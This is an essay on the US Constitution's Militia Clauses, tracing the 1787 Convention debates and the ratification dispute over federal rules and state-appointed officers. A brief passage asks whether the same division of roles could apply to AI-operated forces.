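# The Militia Clauses: Federal Training Rules, State-Appointed Officers, and the Same Division for AI-Operated Forces

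## What the Militia Clauses say and which powers they divide

The Militia Clauses are two provisions of the United States Constitution that divide control of the country's part-time soldiers between Congress and the states. Congress decides how the militia is organized and trained, while the states carry out the training and appoint the officers who teach and lead the men. The provisions, drafted in 1787, are clauses 15 and 16 of Article I, section 8, which lists Congress's powers.

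The militia is the body of citizens who owe part-time military duty under their state. The Heritage Foundation's *The Militia Organization Clause* draws on Noah Webster's 1828 dictionary, which distinguishes militiamen, who attend military exercises on certain days and otherwise follow their usual occupations, from regular troops, whose only occupation is war. Americans used the word both for the companies that drilled and for everyone the law could enroll. Lawyers often preferred the wider sense, and the Supreme Court read clause 16 that way in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008).

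### The powers, verb by verb

Clause 15 lets Congress "provide for calling forth the Militia to execute the Laws of the Union ..." Calling forth means summoning the militia into federal service, where it answers to the President instead of a governor. In the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Calling Forth Clause*, Robert Leider and Gregory Maggs describe a power to summon all or part of the able-bodied civilian population for military emergencies. They also report a legal consensus, with occasional dissent, that the clause's three purposes are the only ones allowed. Congress need not make each call itself. It did at first, but since 1792 it has left the decision to the President by statute.

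A call does not by itself put anyone in federal service. Justice Joseph Story wrote in *Commentaries on the Constitution* (1833) that the President commands militiamen only once they have obeyed the call and begun to muster or march. The Supreme Court had applied the same distinction in *Houston v. Moore* (1820). A Pennsylvania private named Houston ignored a call in 1814, a state court-martial fined him, and he argued that Pennsylvania had no power to punish him. Justice Bushrod Washington reasoned that, under the statutes of the day, federal service began when men reached the place of rendezvous. Houston never went, so he remained under his state's military jurisdiction, and the Court upheld the fine. Washington added that Congress could have set an earlier starting point by law.

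Clause 16 opens with three more verbs: "organizing, arming, and disciplining, the Militia." Organizing means deciding who must serve, how the men form companies and regiments, and how many officers each body has. Arming means deciding what weapons they carry and who supplies them. Disciplining, in 1787, meant prescribing a common system of drill and exercise. Rufus King of Massachusetts explained the word to the Convention in similar terms, according to James Madison in *Records of the Federal Convention*. The delegates disagreed over whether "disciplining" also covered punishment.

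Congress used all three powers in its militia law of May 8, 1792. The law required able-bodied white male citizens between 18 and 45 to enroll, prescribed rules of discipline, and made the men supply their own equipment, which was one of several lawful ways to arm a militia. The Supreme Court's *Perpich v. Department of Defense* (1990) reproduces the equipment list: a good musket or firelock, a bayonet and belt, two spare flints, a knapsack, and a pouch with room for at least 24 cartridges. Men with rifles had a separate list.

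The power to govern the militia is separate and reaches fewer people, because Congress may provide for governing only "such Part of them as may be employed" in federal service. In *Houston v. Moore*, Pennsylvania's side equated this with the power to subject militiamen to the articles of war, the military code that bound regular soldiers. A farmer who drilled four days a year under his governor came under that code only when he entered federal service. Even then he had a safeguard. As the Supreme Court noted, Congress had provided that only militia officers could sit on the courts-martial that tried militiamen, and those officers received their rank from a state.

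The clause ends by reserving to the states "the Appointment of the Officers" and the power to train the militia "according to the discipline prescribed by Congress." Each state decides who holds each rank and how to choose them. In 1787, legislatures elected militia officers in some states and the people elected them in others. Training here means drilling people to the standard Congress sets. In *Perpich*, the Supreme Court called the states' training power a "subordinate authority" and held that it includes no right to "edit the discipline" that Congress prescribes for troops in federal service. Current law keeps the same division for peacetime drill. Under Title 32 of the U.S. Code, which covers the National Guard, the states conduct the training, but the discipline of their land forces must conform to the Army's.

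In *Houston v. Moore*, Justice Washington wrote that if Congress did not legislate, the states could organize, arm and discipline their militias as they thought proper, because they had held those powers before the Constitution and nothing in it took them away. Where Congress had legislated, he thought the states had to stay out, even if their own laws did not contradict the federal ones. He described the power of Congress as "unlimited, except in the two particulars of officering and training." In the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Militia Organization Clause*, Leider and Maggs call the decision fractured and regard the question whether a state may override federal militia legislation as still contested. But if Washington was right about congressional silence, the powers are divided only so far as Congress uses its share, and if it prescribes no training rules, the states control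 both the training and the appointment of officers.

### Who holds each power

The table below shows the division of powers in the constitutional text and in these early readings of it. "Ordinary times" means times when the militia serves under its own governor.

| Power | In ordinary times | In federal service | What the holder can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling forth | Congress, which leaves the decision to the President by statute | The same, for any further call | Summon militia for the three listed purposes; the text requires no state's consent |
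| Organizing | Congress, or each state where Congress has not acted | Congress | Decide who serves and in what units, but not who leads them |
| Arming | Congress, or each state where Congress has not acted | Congress | Fix the weapons and the way of supplying them |
| Disciplining | Congress, or each state where Congress has not acted | Congress | Write the system of drill, but not conduct the drill in ordinary times |
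| Governing | Each state, over its own militia | Congress | Set the military law that binds the troops and the courts that enforce it |
| Appointing officers | Each state | Each state; the text has no exception | Choose officers of every rank, but not set the number of posts |
| Training | Each state | Congress, on the reading in *Perpich* | For a state: drill the men, but only in the prescribed system |
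| Command | The governor | The President | Give orders within the law |

The last row comes from outside the two clauses. Article II, section 2, makes the President commander in chief of the militia, but only "when called into the actual service of the United States." At other times the President is not in a militia officer's chain of command. A militia regiment in federal service is therefore subject to the President's orders and Congress's military law, but a state appointed its officers.

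That third element depends on what the drafters left out. They expressly limited the power to govern the militia to the part in federal service, but they did not say that the states' power to appoint officers ends when that service begins. On the text alone, a colonel who enters federal service keeps his state commission. The President can give him orders and a court-martial can try him, but if he has to be replaced, his state still chooses the successor.

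One argument against reading so much into the omission is that the states' authority over training has no exception for federal service either. The Supreme Court still concluded in *Perpich* that a power to govern troops in federal service must include a power to continue training them. The same could be argued of appointment, since it is odd to govern a regiment and have no say in who leads it. But that would limit an unqualified reservation to peacetime, when the drafters had shown in the same sentence that they knew how to write such a limit. *Perpich* also did not need to go so far, because the soldiers in that case had entered federal service as members of the Army, and the Court held that clause 16 did not apply to them while they were there.

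Story was also troubled by a related question about who commands militia in federal service when the President cannot be present in person, as is usually the case. It was unclear whether the President may place a regular army officer over the militia or must leave command to the militia's own officers, subject only to him. No competent court had decided the point when Story wrote. He thought that an exclusive right of militia officers to command would cause great embarrassment whenever militia and regulars served together, which is a practical objection rather than a textual one. State appointment gives the states a real hold on a force in the field if their officers have that right, but much less of one if a regular general can simply take over.

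### Why a militia mattered

Many Americans of the 1780s feared a standing army, a permanent body of professional soldiers, and preferred to rely on the militia. The Heritage Foundation's *The Armies Clause* traces the fear to British political thought, which treated professional soldiers as a faction with its own interests. They lived under military law, without ordinary civilian liberties, and had the weapons to overthrow a government or serve an oppressive ruler. Americans had a recent example from March 1783, when Continental Army officers encamped at Newburgh, New York, threatened to march on Congress. Militiamen, by contrast, lived and worked among the people a tyrant would want them to coerce. Madison told the Convention that large standing armies were the greatest danger to liberty and that the best way to prevent them was to provide for a good militia. Daus-Haberle (2021) goes further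 and argues that the militia put political restraints on the executive because it was popular, deliberative and loyal to the states. Congress could authorize a large regular army, or it could make the President rely on men who might balk. But militiamen's attachment to their neighbors could also turn them against their own government. During Shays' Rebellion, the 1786 rising in Massachusetts, many of the state's militiamen sided with the rebels. Few of the drafters thought untrained men could defend the country, which is why they wanted a common discipline.

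### The precedent in the Articles of Confederation

The Articles of Confederation, the agreement that joined the thirteen states before the Constitution, already let states choose most officers of a common force while Congress made its rules. Article VII is the nearest American precedent for state-appointed officers. In the official text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, it covers land forces that a state raises "for the common defence." The state's legislature appointed "all officers of or under the rank of colonel," or chose another way to appoint them, and the state filled any vacancy. Under Article IX, Congress appointed the officers above the regiment, made the rules for the government of the forces and directed their operations.

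Article VII, however, covered troops raised for the war effort of the whole Confederation. The militia at home came under Article VI, which required every state to keep up "a well regulated and disciplined militia" but gave Congress no part in its drill. Leider and Maggs point out that Congress also could not call the militia forth by its own authority. The Constitution gave Congress both powers, but it also removed the rank limit on the states' right to appoint officers. Clause 16 does not mention colonels, so a state chooses its militia generals too. The Constitution has no counterpart to the Articles' express rule on vacancies, so who replaces a colonel must be inferred.

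### The National Guard and two open questions

The National Guard is today's organized militia. The U.S. Code defines it as the state land and air forces that are trained and have their officers appointed under clause 16, are federally recognized, and are equipped wholly or partly at federal expense. Since 1933, its members have also belonged to a federal reserve, an arrangement called dual enlistment. They set aside their state status while on active federal duty.

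That second membership has greatly changed how much the old text matters. Leider and Maggs write that the division of the militia between Congress and the states now has little practical application. The first question, then, is whether the division restrained anyone while it lasted.

The other question is whether the old division could be rebuilt for AI-operated forces, military units in which AI systems, rather than human soldiers, make most of the decisions and carry out most of the actions. Such a force would also have a rule-setter, who decides the standing rules it must follow, and a commander, who gives its units orders within those rules. Rebuilding the division would mean keeping these two roles separate.

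## How the Convention of 1787 arrived at the division

The delegates to the Constitutional Convention settled who would control the militia in two days of debate, 18 and 23 August 1787, with a committee at work in between. Eleven state delegations had one vote each, and an evenly split delegation counted as divided. The draft already let Congress call the militia forth but gave it no say over the men's weapons, organization or drill before then. The delegates argued about that gap.

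George Mason of Virginia raised the subject on the 18th. He hoped the country would have no peacetime army beyond a few garrisons, so the militia had to be ready, and he thought thirteen states would never agree on one system if each controlled its own drill. Madison records that the delegates dealt with the army before Mason made his full motion. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts wanted to cap it in peacetime at two or three thousand men. General Charles Cotesworth Pinckney of South Carolina asked whether the country was to raise no troops until somebody attacked it. No state supported the cap. Without it, delegates who feared a large army had more reason to want a militia that could fight.

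### Dividing by function, by occasion or by numbers

Mason moved that Congress make laws for the "regulation and discipline" of the state militias, while the states kept the power to appoint officers. He proposed this division before anyone had spoken against federal regulation, so state appointment did not begin as a concession to opponents. General Pinckney supported him, citing a case from the Revolutionary War in which differences between the states' militias had caused serious harm.

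Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut thought Mason's motion went too far. He proposed that all militia have the same arms and exercise, but that Congress govern them only in actual federal service and regulate a state's militia only where the state neglected to do so. His motion did not specify who would judge whether a state had neglected this duty. If Congress was the judge, it would have held more power than the wording suggests. Ellsworth expected the states to "pine away to nothing" without their militias, and he thought a distant government could not reach every part of the Union or adapt to the people's habits. Later that day he gave the example that a fine of three or four shillings would produce more obedience in New England than forty lashes in some other places.

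John Dickinson of Delaware wanted Congress to control one fourth of the militia at a time, with rotation eventually disciplining the whole. Mason, fearing "creating insuperable objections to the plan," withdrew his first motion and proposed federal power over no more than one tenth of the militia in any one year, again with state-appointed officers. He intended a select militia, a limited body that would get the serious training. Ellsworth replied that the great body of the militia would then decline ruinously. General Pinckney called it an incurable evil to have one part under the federal government and another under the states, and he revived Mason's original motion.

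John Langdon of New Hampshire seconded him. Langdon was no more afraid of the federal government than of the states, and worried more about "the confusion of the different authorities" than about either. Madison thought the power belonged with whoever had charge of the public defence and "did not seem in its nature to be divisible between two distinct authorities." He argued that no single state felt the danger to the whole country, and that none had enough confidence that the others would do their part. On that reasoning, a state that drilled its citizens could expect its neighbors to drill theirs less, and so had a reason to cut back too.

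Yet the motion that Langdon seconded also divided authority, because it left the appointment of officers to the states. Neither man objected to that on the 18th, though both objected to splitting the power to make the rules. Only George Read of Delaware came close to the separate question of whether a force can safely take its rules from one government and its officers from another. He doubted that the states should appoint the officers at all. If they did, he wanted the governors to choose them, instead of the legislatures or the voters.

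Roger Sherman of Connecticut, who had seconded Ellsworth, argued that the states might need their militias against invasion and insurrection and to enforce their own laws. He noted that when they gave Congress a power to tax, they had kept one for themselves. Mason thought this argument strong enough to add an exception for whatever part of the militia a state required for its own use. Gerry said that the militia was the last thing the states had left to surrender, and that taking it would put as black a mark on the plan as the one set on Cain. Charles Pinckney, the general's younger cousin, expected the states to see that they had to surrender it, but he had little faith in militia and wanted "a real military force" as well.

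The delegates voted eight states to two to refer the matter to a committee of one member from each state. Connecticut and New Jersey voted no, and Maryland was divided. The records disagree about which plans the committee received. According to Madison, they were Mason's one-tenth motion and the original motion, which General Pinckney had revived. The Convention's official Journal lists the original motion and Ellsworth's alternative. The Quill Project's *Grand Convention at Philadelphia, May to September, 1787* (2021), a digital reconstruction of the proceedings, follows Madison.

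### The committee adds state training

Five of the committee's eleven members had spoken about the militia on the 18th: Mason, Dickinson, Sherman, Langdon and General Pinckney. Rufus King represented Massachusetts, and Madison, Ellsworth and Gerry were not members. William Livingston of New Jersey delivered the report, which appears in Teaching American History's *Tuesday, August 21*. The report's militia clause already divided the powers as clause 16 does.

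The committee dropped every numerical limit and kept Mason's division by function. It used Ellsworth's division by occasion only for the power to govern, which lends some support to the Journal's version of what the delegates had referred. The committee also added a clause requiring the states to train the militia under federal rules, which neither Mason's motions nor Ellsworth's had mentioned. Madison recorded the committee's text without its reasons, so the clause's author is unknown.

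### What "disciplining" covered

Madison's notes are the main source for what delegates said on 23 August, but he did not write the surviving pages at the time. Hazzard (2019), in *22 Aug to 17 Sept*, sets out the historian Mary Sarah Bilder's evidence. From 22 August the notes are on different paper, have far fewer corrections and include passages from the Journal in the main text, whereas Madison had added such passages to his earlier notes afterwards. Bilder dates these sheets to late 1789. The historian Stuart Leibiger, in a review of her book published as Commonplace's *James Madison*, accepts that Madison wrote them two years late but rejects her suspicion that he falsified the record. Uzzell (2021), in *Madison’s Offering at Clio’s Altar*, thinks Madison was probably replacing an earlier draft and finds the result remarkably reliable. The Journal's vote tallies on the militia match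 Madison's, except for one state on one question, but there is no similar support for his account of the speeches. James McHenry of Maryland also kept notes that day, but on the militia he wrote down only the text of the clause.

Sherman opened by moving to strike the training provision, saying the states would have that authority anyway if they did not give it up. His colleague Ellsworth disagreed, because the same reasoning would remove the states' right to appoint officers. He also warned that "discipline" was a term "of vast extent" that might be read to include all power over the militia.

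King explained that by organizing, the committee meant proportioning the officers and men, and by arming, specifying the kind, size and caliber of weapons. Disciplining meant prescribing the manual exercise (the set motions for handling a musket) and evolutions (movements to change formation). Sherman then withdrew his motion, but Gerry objected strongly. He said that the power as King described it made the states "drill-sergeants," and that he would as soon see the citizens of Massachusetts disarmed as take the command from the states. The comparison fits the training power well, since a drill sergeant teaches from a manual that somebody else wrote, but it leaves out the states' appointment of officers.

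Madison said that, as King had defined the terms, "arming" did not include supplying weapons, and "disciplining" did not include penalties or courts-martial to enforce them. King replied that arming included deciding whether the men, the states or the national treasury would supply the weapons, and that laws for disciplining "must involve penalties and every thing necessary for enforcing penalties." General Pinckney later supported the committee's clause on the understanding that it covered fines. The delegates never voted on whether "disciplining" included penalties, so they adopted the word while its meaning was still in dispute.

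Madison's and King's readings led to different results for a militiaman who missed muster. If Madison was right, Congress could publish the drill manual, but only the state could fine the absentee, so the federal standard would depend on the state's willingness to enforce it. King's reading let Congress set the fine and provide for collecting it.

In *The Militia Clauses and the Original War Powers*, Daus (2021) sides with Madison. Daus notes that the clause refers to training "according to the discipline" that Congress prescribes, and that in 1779 Congress had adopted Baron von Steuben's regulations for the "order and discipline" of the troops, which covered matters such as marching in line and the beats of the drum. Daus also argues that if disciplining included punishment, the separate power of "governing" would be partly superfluous. This third argument is weaker than the other two, because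 under King's reading Congress could fine men for missing drill in peacetime and still need a further power to put them under military law in federal service. King had also sat on the committee that wrote the clause, so his account of its meaning carries some extra weight, though it could not bind the delegates who voted.

### The votes of 23 August

The two substitutes in the table failed on motions to postpone the committee's clause and take them up instead.

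| Question | Vote | States in the minority | What the vote settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonathan Dayton's substitute: one system of discipline for all militia, other federal powers only over the part in federal service | 3 to 8 | New Jersey, Maryland and Georgia in favor | Congress's power to organize and arm would not wait for federal service |
| Ellsworth and Sherman's substitute: a federal plan for the states to carry out | 1 to 10 | Connecticut in favor | Congress would do more than draw up a plan |
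| Return the clause to committee | Lost, no count given | Not recorded | The committee's text stayed before the delegates |
| Federal power to organize, arm and discipline the militia, and to govern it in federal service | 9 to 2 | Connecticut and Maryland against | Congress got the power |
| Madison's amendment: states appoint only officers below the rank of general | 3 to 8 | New Hampshire, South Carolina and Georgia in favor | Congress would not get the choice of generals |
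| State appointment of officers | Unanimous | None | The states kept every rank |
| State training to the federal discipline | 7 to 4 | Delaware, Virginia, South Carolina and Georgia against | The states would conduct the drill |

Dayton of New Jersey explained his objection to "so absolute a uniformity" after his own substitute proposal had lost. He said some states needed a greater proportion of cavalry than others, and that rifles suited some places and muskets others. His proposal would have let Congress set a common drill but left the ordinary choice of weapons and units to the states, along with all other authority it did not give to Congress.

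The ten-to-one defeat of Ellsworth and Sherman is harder to explain. Their proposal had Congress establish "an uniformity of arms, exercise & organization" and govern the militia in federal service, which looks close to what the Convention adopted minutes or hours later. Madison described its object as giving the plan for the militia to the federal government and its execution to the states. The proposal met one of the two main arguments for federal power, the need for uniformity, because that required only a common set of rules. It did not meet the other, state neglect, which required someone who could enforce the rules.

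Madison argued that the states already neglected their militias and would neglect them more as they came to rely on the Union, just as each county would have done if it had been solely responsible for its own men. Leaving discipline to the states, he said, would work no better than requisitions, the Confederation's demands for money, which the states often did not pay. Luther Martin of Maryland disagreed, predicting that the federal government would attend to the militia less than the states did.

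Langdon could not see why anyone distrusted either government, since both belonged to the people. He compared moving a power from one to the other to taking it out of his left hand and putting it into his right, where he could use it better. Gerry replied that the transfer went from the right hand to the left. He asked whether liberty would be as safe with eighty or a hundred men drawn from the whole continent as with two or three hundred from a single state. His objection was about representation, because a smaller and more distant legislature would be easier to corrupt and harder to watch.

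Gerry and Sherman had more success opposing Madison's amendment to let the federal government appoint the militia's generals. The amendment would have left the states to appoint officers up to the rank of colonel, as the Articles of Confederation did for troops raised for the common defence. Sherman called this "absolutely inadmissible." He said that if the people were so far asleep as to let the federal government appoint the militia's most influential officers, every man of discernment would sound the alarm. Gerry warned that pushing the states too far could bring civil war. Madison answered that disunion was the greatest danger and that the common government needed sufficient powers to guard against it. Virginia, his own state, voted against the amendment. Teaching American History's *Journal of the Federal Convention* records Georgia as voting no too, and gives the count as 2 to 9.

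The last vote, on which no speech is recorded, left militia training to the state governments, whose neglect had been Madison's main argument for a federal power. Congress could now legislate, but it could make the states' training effective only through whatever penalties "disciplining" allowed, and Madison and King had left open what those were.

The roll calls also show that no stable majority wanted the whole arrangement. Only five delegations (New Hampshire, Massachusetts, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and North Carolina) voted for both the federal power and state training. Connecticut and Maryland opposed the federal power but supported state training, which would have failed five to six if they had joined the four states against it. Virginia and Delaware voted for federal rules and state officers of every rank, as Mason had first moved, but against the training clause.

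### Randolph's claim that the power could not be abused

Edmund Randolph, the governor of Virginia, thought the supporters of state control were guarding against an impossible danger. He asked how anyone could bring the militia into the field and make them "commit suicide on themselves." He argued that the power by its nature could not be abused "unless indeed the whole mass should be corrupted." He said he favored restraining the federal government wherever there was danger, but he saw none here.

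His argument extends the familiar case for a militia, that its men would balk at coercing their neighbors, to the claim that the people will not willingly oppress themselves. This is persuasive if the government targets everyone at once. But oppression usually falls on particular people, and a government can send the militia of one region against another, or men of one party against their rivals. It then needs only the cooperation of the men who turn out and does not have to corrupt the whole people. Shays' Rebellion had just supplied evidence both ways, since some militiamen sided with the rebels while others marched against their fellow citizens and put the rising down.

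Randolph's argument also does not address neglect. If Congress took over the rules and then let the militia decay, as Martin predicted, the good character of the men would not help. Randolph himself accused the states of this kind of neglect, saying that their legislators "courted popularity too much to enforce a proper discipline." Daus places this remark in Virginia's ratification debate, but Madison recorded it in Philadelphia.

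Randolph's reasoning makes the division of powers unnecessary as a safeguard. If men will not fight their own neighbors, they will refuse under a federal colonel as well as under a state one. Randolph accordingly claimed less for state appointment of officers, saying that it protected the people against "every apprehension that could produce murmur." This meant calming public fears that he had just denied had any basis.

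### A compromise that some delegates valued as a check

On both days, much of the argument for state authority concerned what people would accept. Mason limited his proposal to a tenth of the militia because he feared objections to the plan. Ellsworth said it was useless to ask the states to hand over the militia, and Sherman said they would not give up the point. The delegates had good reason to take these warnings seriously because they needed the states to ratify the Constitution.

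Some evidence, mostly from the quarrel over generals, also suggests that the delegates designed the division as a check. Sherman's reply makes little sense unless he thought the power to appoint senior officers was dangerous in federal hands, and Gerry plainly distrusted the government they were creating. But in Madison's account, no delegate explained how state-appointed officers would restrain that government, or predicted that a colonel would refuse an unlawful order or a governor would hold back his regiments. Over the following months, supporters of the Constitution argued publicly that officers would stay loyal to the states that chose them. Daus concludes that the framers wanted both to keep any one actor from gathering too much power and to satisfy state officials who valued militia commissions as patronage. This is a reasonable account of the views of the Constitution's defenders,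 but its evidence that the officers were meant as a check comes mainly from what those defenders said after the Convention.

The calling-forth power also counts against reading the whole scheme as a carefully planned restraint. On the same Thursday, the delegates unanimously agreed to let Congress provide for calling out the militia, after striking the words "enforce treaties" as superfluous. They had argued at length over the militia's muskets and generals, but there is no recorded debate over letting Congress take the militia out of a governor's control, and Madison records no proposal to require a state's consent.

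Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania, who had moved that change, later offered a different explanation. In a letter of January 1815, *Gouverneur Morris to Moss Kent*, he wrote that the drafters had restricted federal power over the militia to stop the country from relying on an expensive and inefficient force, and that they had hoped the restriction, together with the fear of a standing army, would push Congress into building a navy. No delegate gives that reason in the debates of August 1787. Charles Pinckney shared Morris's low opinion of militia but favored federal control, while Sherman and Ellsworth defended state authority because they thought the states needed their militias. Morris may have reported his own motive accurately, but it does not explain the votes.

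The militia compromise did not win every delegate's support for the Constitution. Gerry, Mason and Randolph refused to sign on 17 September. The Center for the Study of the American Constitution attributes their refusal to the central government's increased power and the lack of a bill of rights. The National Park Service's *The Army and the Militia* lists the militia compromise among Gerry's reasons for opposing ratification.

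The division was therefore both a compromise and a check, but the record contains much stronger evidence of the compromise. State appointment of officers was in the plan from Mason's first motion, and only Read and Madison questioned it. The delegates bargained over how far federal rules would reach and who would conduct the drill, and they settled those points with different majorities. Some believed that state officers would make the country safer, but they left it to others to explain how.

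## The ratification dispute over state-appointed officers, 1787 to 1788

When the Constitution went to the states for approval, its supporters, the Federalists, told the public that state-appointed officers would keep the militia loyal to the states. Its opponents, the Antifederalists, seldom denied that the officers would feel this loyalty. They argued that Congress could make it worthless through its power over the militia's rules, without appointing any officers or giving an order that an officer could refuse.

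### Why appointment might secure loyalty

Alexander Hamilton made the best-known defense of the clause in *The Federalist 29* (January 1788). He found the idea of danger from the militia so far-fetched that he did not know whether to answer it seriously or with mockery. Militiamen, he wrote, were sons, brothers and neighbors who mixed daily with everyone else and shared their interests. He argued that the states' sole right to appoint the officers should end any remaining unease, because it would always give the states "a preponderating influence over the militia."

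At Virginia's ratifying convention on 14 June 1788, Edmund Randolph explained how appointment produces influence, which Hamilton had not done. Randolph had refused to sign the Constitution in Philadelphia but now supported it. He said that federal officers are attached to the federal government because they owe it their posts, and that militia officers would be attached to their states for the same reason. He thought this would hold even for corrupt officers, who would have no motive to favor a government that had not appointed them. He added that the states could pick men known for their devotion to their country. *Foreign Spectator VIII*, a Philadelphia newspaper essay of November 1788, went further, calling state appointment and training "a perfect security" against federal encroachment.

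A Virginia delegate named Clay attacked this reasoning. Militia officers would swear to obey the superior power of Congress, he said, so choosing them gave the states no check. Clay overstated the oath, because Article VI of the Constitution requires state officers to swear to support the Constitution, not to obey Congress in everything. A colonel could cite that oath to refuse an unlawful order, but he would first have to be sure that the order was unlawful, and he would often have no good way to tell.

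Most opponents made a different argument. "John DeWitt," in *John DeWitt IV* (December 1787; some editions number the essay V), told the citizens of Massachusetts that the right to appoint officers was "an insult" if Congress could neglect to arm, organize and discipline the men under them. He thought the drafters had included it as bait. His objection concedes everything Randolph said about loyalty. A colonel can restrain a government by refusing to lead his men where it wants them, or by leading them against it. Refusal matters only if the government needs those men, and resistance is possible only if they have weapons, know how to use them and will follow him. Congress's rules could affect all these conditions before any dispute over an order arose.

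### Neglect, and the claim that states could fill the gap

George Mason argued in Virginia that Congress could ruin the militia through neglect, by finding pretexts not to arm it or prescribe a proper discipline for it. Mason believed the states could not step in, because the federal power to arm and discipline was exclusive. Their right to train the men would not help, since they could only teach the discipline Congress prescribed, and Congress might never prescribe one. The militia would become useless, which would give Congress an excuse for a permanent army. The officers would still hold their state commissions but would have no effective force to lead.

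Mason claimed that disarmament by neglect had a precedent. He said a former governor of Pennsylvania had advised Parliament some forty years earlier to disarm the colonists covertly by letting their militias decline through disuse. William Grayson, another Virginia delegate, feared that Congress would neglect the militias of some states and not others. He said England had an excellent militia law and 30,000 select militiamen, while the militias of Scotland and Ireland got no such attention.

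Luther Martin wrote in *Genuine Information* (1788), his report to the Maryland legislature on the Philadelphia Convention, that citizens might regard neglect of the militia as a favor, because it would free them from militia duty to pursue their own business or pleasures. If a state prepared its militia to resist, he expected the federal government to treat the state as guilty of rebellion or treason and send in troops.

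Foreign Spectator thought such neglect impossible without "a treasonable design," and did not believe that so much corruption could last in a body that the people elected and frequently changed. This does not answer Martin, because elections restrain a legislature that does what voters dislike, and his point was that voters might like being left alone. Members of Congress could also ruin the militia just as thoroughly without a treasonable design, if they merely wanted to save money and spare their constituents tedious days of drill.

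The Federalists mainly replied that the states kept a concurrent power, one that both governments could use. James Madison told the Virginia convention that the Constitution gave Congress the power to arm the militia without taking it from the states. George Nicholas argued that the drafters had used words of exclusion where they meant to exclude the states, so elsewhere both governments could act unless it was impossible for both to do so.

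John Marshall, the future Chief Justice, gave the fullest version of this argument two days later. He argued that the states had commanded their militias before the Constitution. They had received that power from the people, not from the federal government, so they kept it unless the Constitution took it away. The Constitution expressly made Congress's power over the federal district exclusive, but the militia clauses did not use that word. Article I, section 10, which lists what states may not do, did not remove the states' power over their militias either. If Congress neglected Virginia's militia, Marshall said, Virginia could import weapons and arm the militia itself.

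Patrick Henry objected that if Congress and the states shared the power to arm the militia, they also shared the power to appoint its officers, and Congress could commission colonels, which nobody believed. He also pictured the militia paying for two sets of arms and uniforms. Nicholas replied that the Constitution expressly denied Congress the powers of appointment and training, but did not expressly deny the states the power to arm. He added that a state would have no reason to arm men whom Congress had already armed.

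Henry made a stronger point when he asked why the Constitution should not state this power if everyone agreed that the states had it. He warned that "implication will not save you" when an army of veterans arrives. *Federal Farmer 18* (January 1788) had already noted that no words barred the states from making militia laws, so whether they could make them would depend on inference from the nature of the power. If two legislatures could not both exercise it, the states would lose it even where Congress did nothing. The essay also suggested a reading more favorable to the states, in which a power "to provide for" organizing the militia might mean only a power to prescribe a general plan, which the states would carry out through their own laws.

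The Federalists had the stronger legal argument in this exchange, and Justice Washington later sided with them in *Houston v. Moore*. But the Federalists' reply covers only the case where Congress fails to act. Washington also thought the states had to keep out of whatever Congress had regulated. If so, a weak militia law could do more damage than no law, because it would leave the men badly prepared and stop the states from doing better.

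Marshall also argued that the states could act, but he gave them no reason to. In the same speech where he called the power concurrent, Madison weakened this argument by recalling that every state had neglected its militia when the states alone were responsible. If the states behaved as before, they were unlikely to make up for Congress's failures, especially since the voters who were glad to escape federal drill would also elect the state legislators. Martin, however, expected the states to take more care in future, because a sound militia would be their only chance of surviving against a powerful federal government.

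The Virginia convention ratified the Constitution but asked for an amendment giving each state the power to organize, arm and discipline its own militia whenever Congress omitted or neglected to do so. North Carolina's convention made the same request. Mason had said he could accept the federal power to arm and discipline the militia with an express declaration of this kind. Henry wanted instead to keep Congress out until the states had refused or neglected to act, much as Oliver Ellsworth had proposed in Philadelphia. As Leider and Maggs write for the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, the country never adopted any of the proposals to change the balance between the federal government and the states.

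### A small corps in place of the whole people

Congress could also keep a well-trained militia but change who belonged to it. The Federal Farmer described a government that forms a select militia, largely of young men with little to do at home, arms and drills them partly at public expense, and keeps them ready to march. Because it can rely on this corps, the government neglects everyone else, and men with families and property end up without weapons or the knowledge to use them.

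A state could appoint every officer in a select militia and still lose most of its protection. The colonels would command men who, in the Federal Farmer's view, lacked lasting interests and attachments in the community and so had less reason to refuse to coerce it. If the officers refused to act, they could not call on an armed public to support them. *The Dissent of the Minority of the Pennsylvania Convention* (December 1787) also predicted that Congress would turn to the young first, because a select militia of young men would "best answer the purposes of government."

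Hamilton answered this fear by recommending a select corps himself. He argued that even tolerable skill in military movements took more than a day or a week to acquire. Drilling the whole population often enough would cost the country labor worth nearly as much as the civil governments of all the states, and people would not put up with it for long. He proposed having the general public properly armed, assembling them once or twice a year to check their equipment, and giving serious training only to a corps "of moderate extent." He expected its members to defend their own rights and those of their fellow citizens.

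The argument from cost is strong, and the Federal Farmer did not answer it. He accepted that not everyone had to serve actively, but he still wanted the whole people armed and taught alike to use their arms, especially when young. Yet Hamilton's reason for trusting militiamen, that they lived among their neighbors and shared their habits, fits a general militia better than the one he proposed. Members of a corps that trained for some weeks a year would still live that way, but they would be less typical of the public than a militia of everyone, and the public would depend on them more. Who chooses the officers therefore matters a great deal under Hamilton's plan.

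The Federal Farmer accepted a division of powers. If the Constitution guaranteed a militia of all men capable of bearing arms, he would let Congress prescribe a uniform plan while the states formed and trained the men, appointed the officers and managed everything outside federal service. He said this would combine "energy and safety." His proposal was very close to clause 16, with an added guarantee about who would serve in the ranks. He also wanted to require the state legislature's consent before its militia could stay in federal service beyond a set period.

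On 16 June Mason said that the militia currently consisted of the whole people, apart from a few public officers, but that Congress might one day exempt the upper classes. He feared that lawmakers would then have little sympathy for those who still had to serve, and could punish them more harshly. Nicholas doubted that representatives would approve such exemptions when every Virginian with twenty-five acres could vote in their elections. He also complained that one opponent feared a select militia while another feared that there would be none. Mason replied that his colleague had favored a select militia and that he himself had objected only to the exemptions. In Philadelphia, however, Mason had proposed federal control of a tenth of the militia at a time.

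### Punishments that would make men hate the service

Mason also warned that Congress could destroy the militia through excessive discipline. Congress could decide that "disciplining" includes punishment, put militiamen under martial law in peacetime, prescribe degrading penalties, and march the men from one end of the continent to the other. Eventually they would hate the service so much that they would cry out, "Give us a standing army!" Congress could then abolish the militia with the men's approval. State-appointed officers would be a poor defense against this and might make matters worse, because they would run the drills where the hated rules applied.

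The Pennsylvania minority said Congress might impose fines of any amount, humiliating corporal punishment, and death by sentence of a court-martial. It also objected that the Constitution did not exempt people whose conscience forbade them to bear arms. Henry pointed out that Virginia's bill of rights prohibited unusual and severe punishments, while the proposed Constitution had no bill of rights to restrain Congress.

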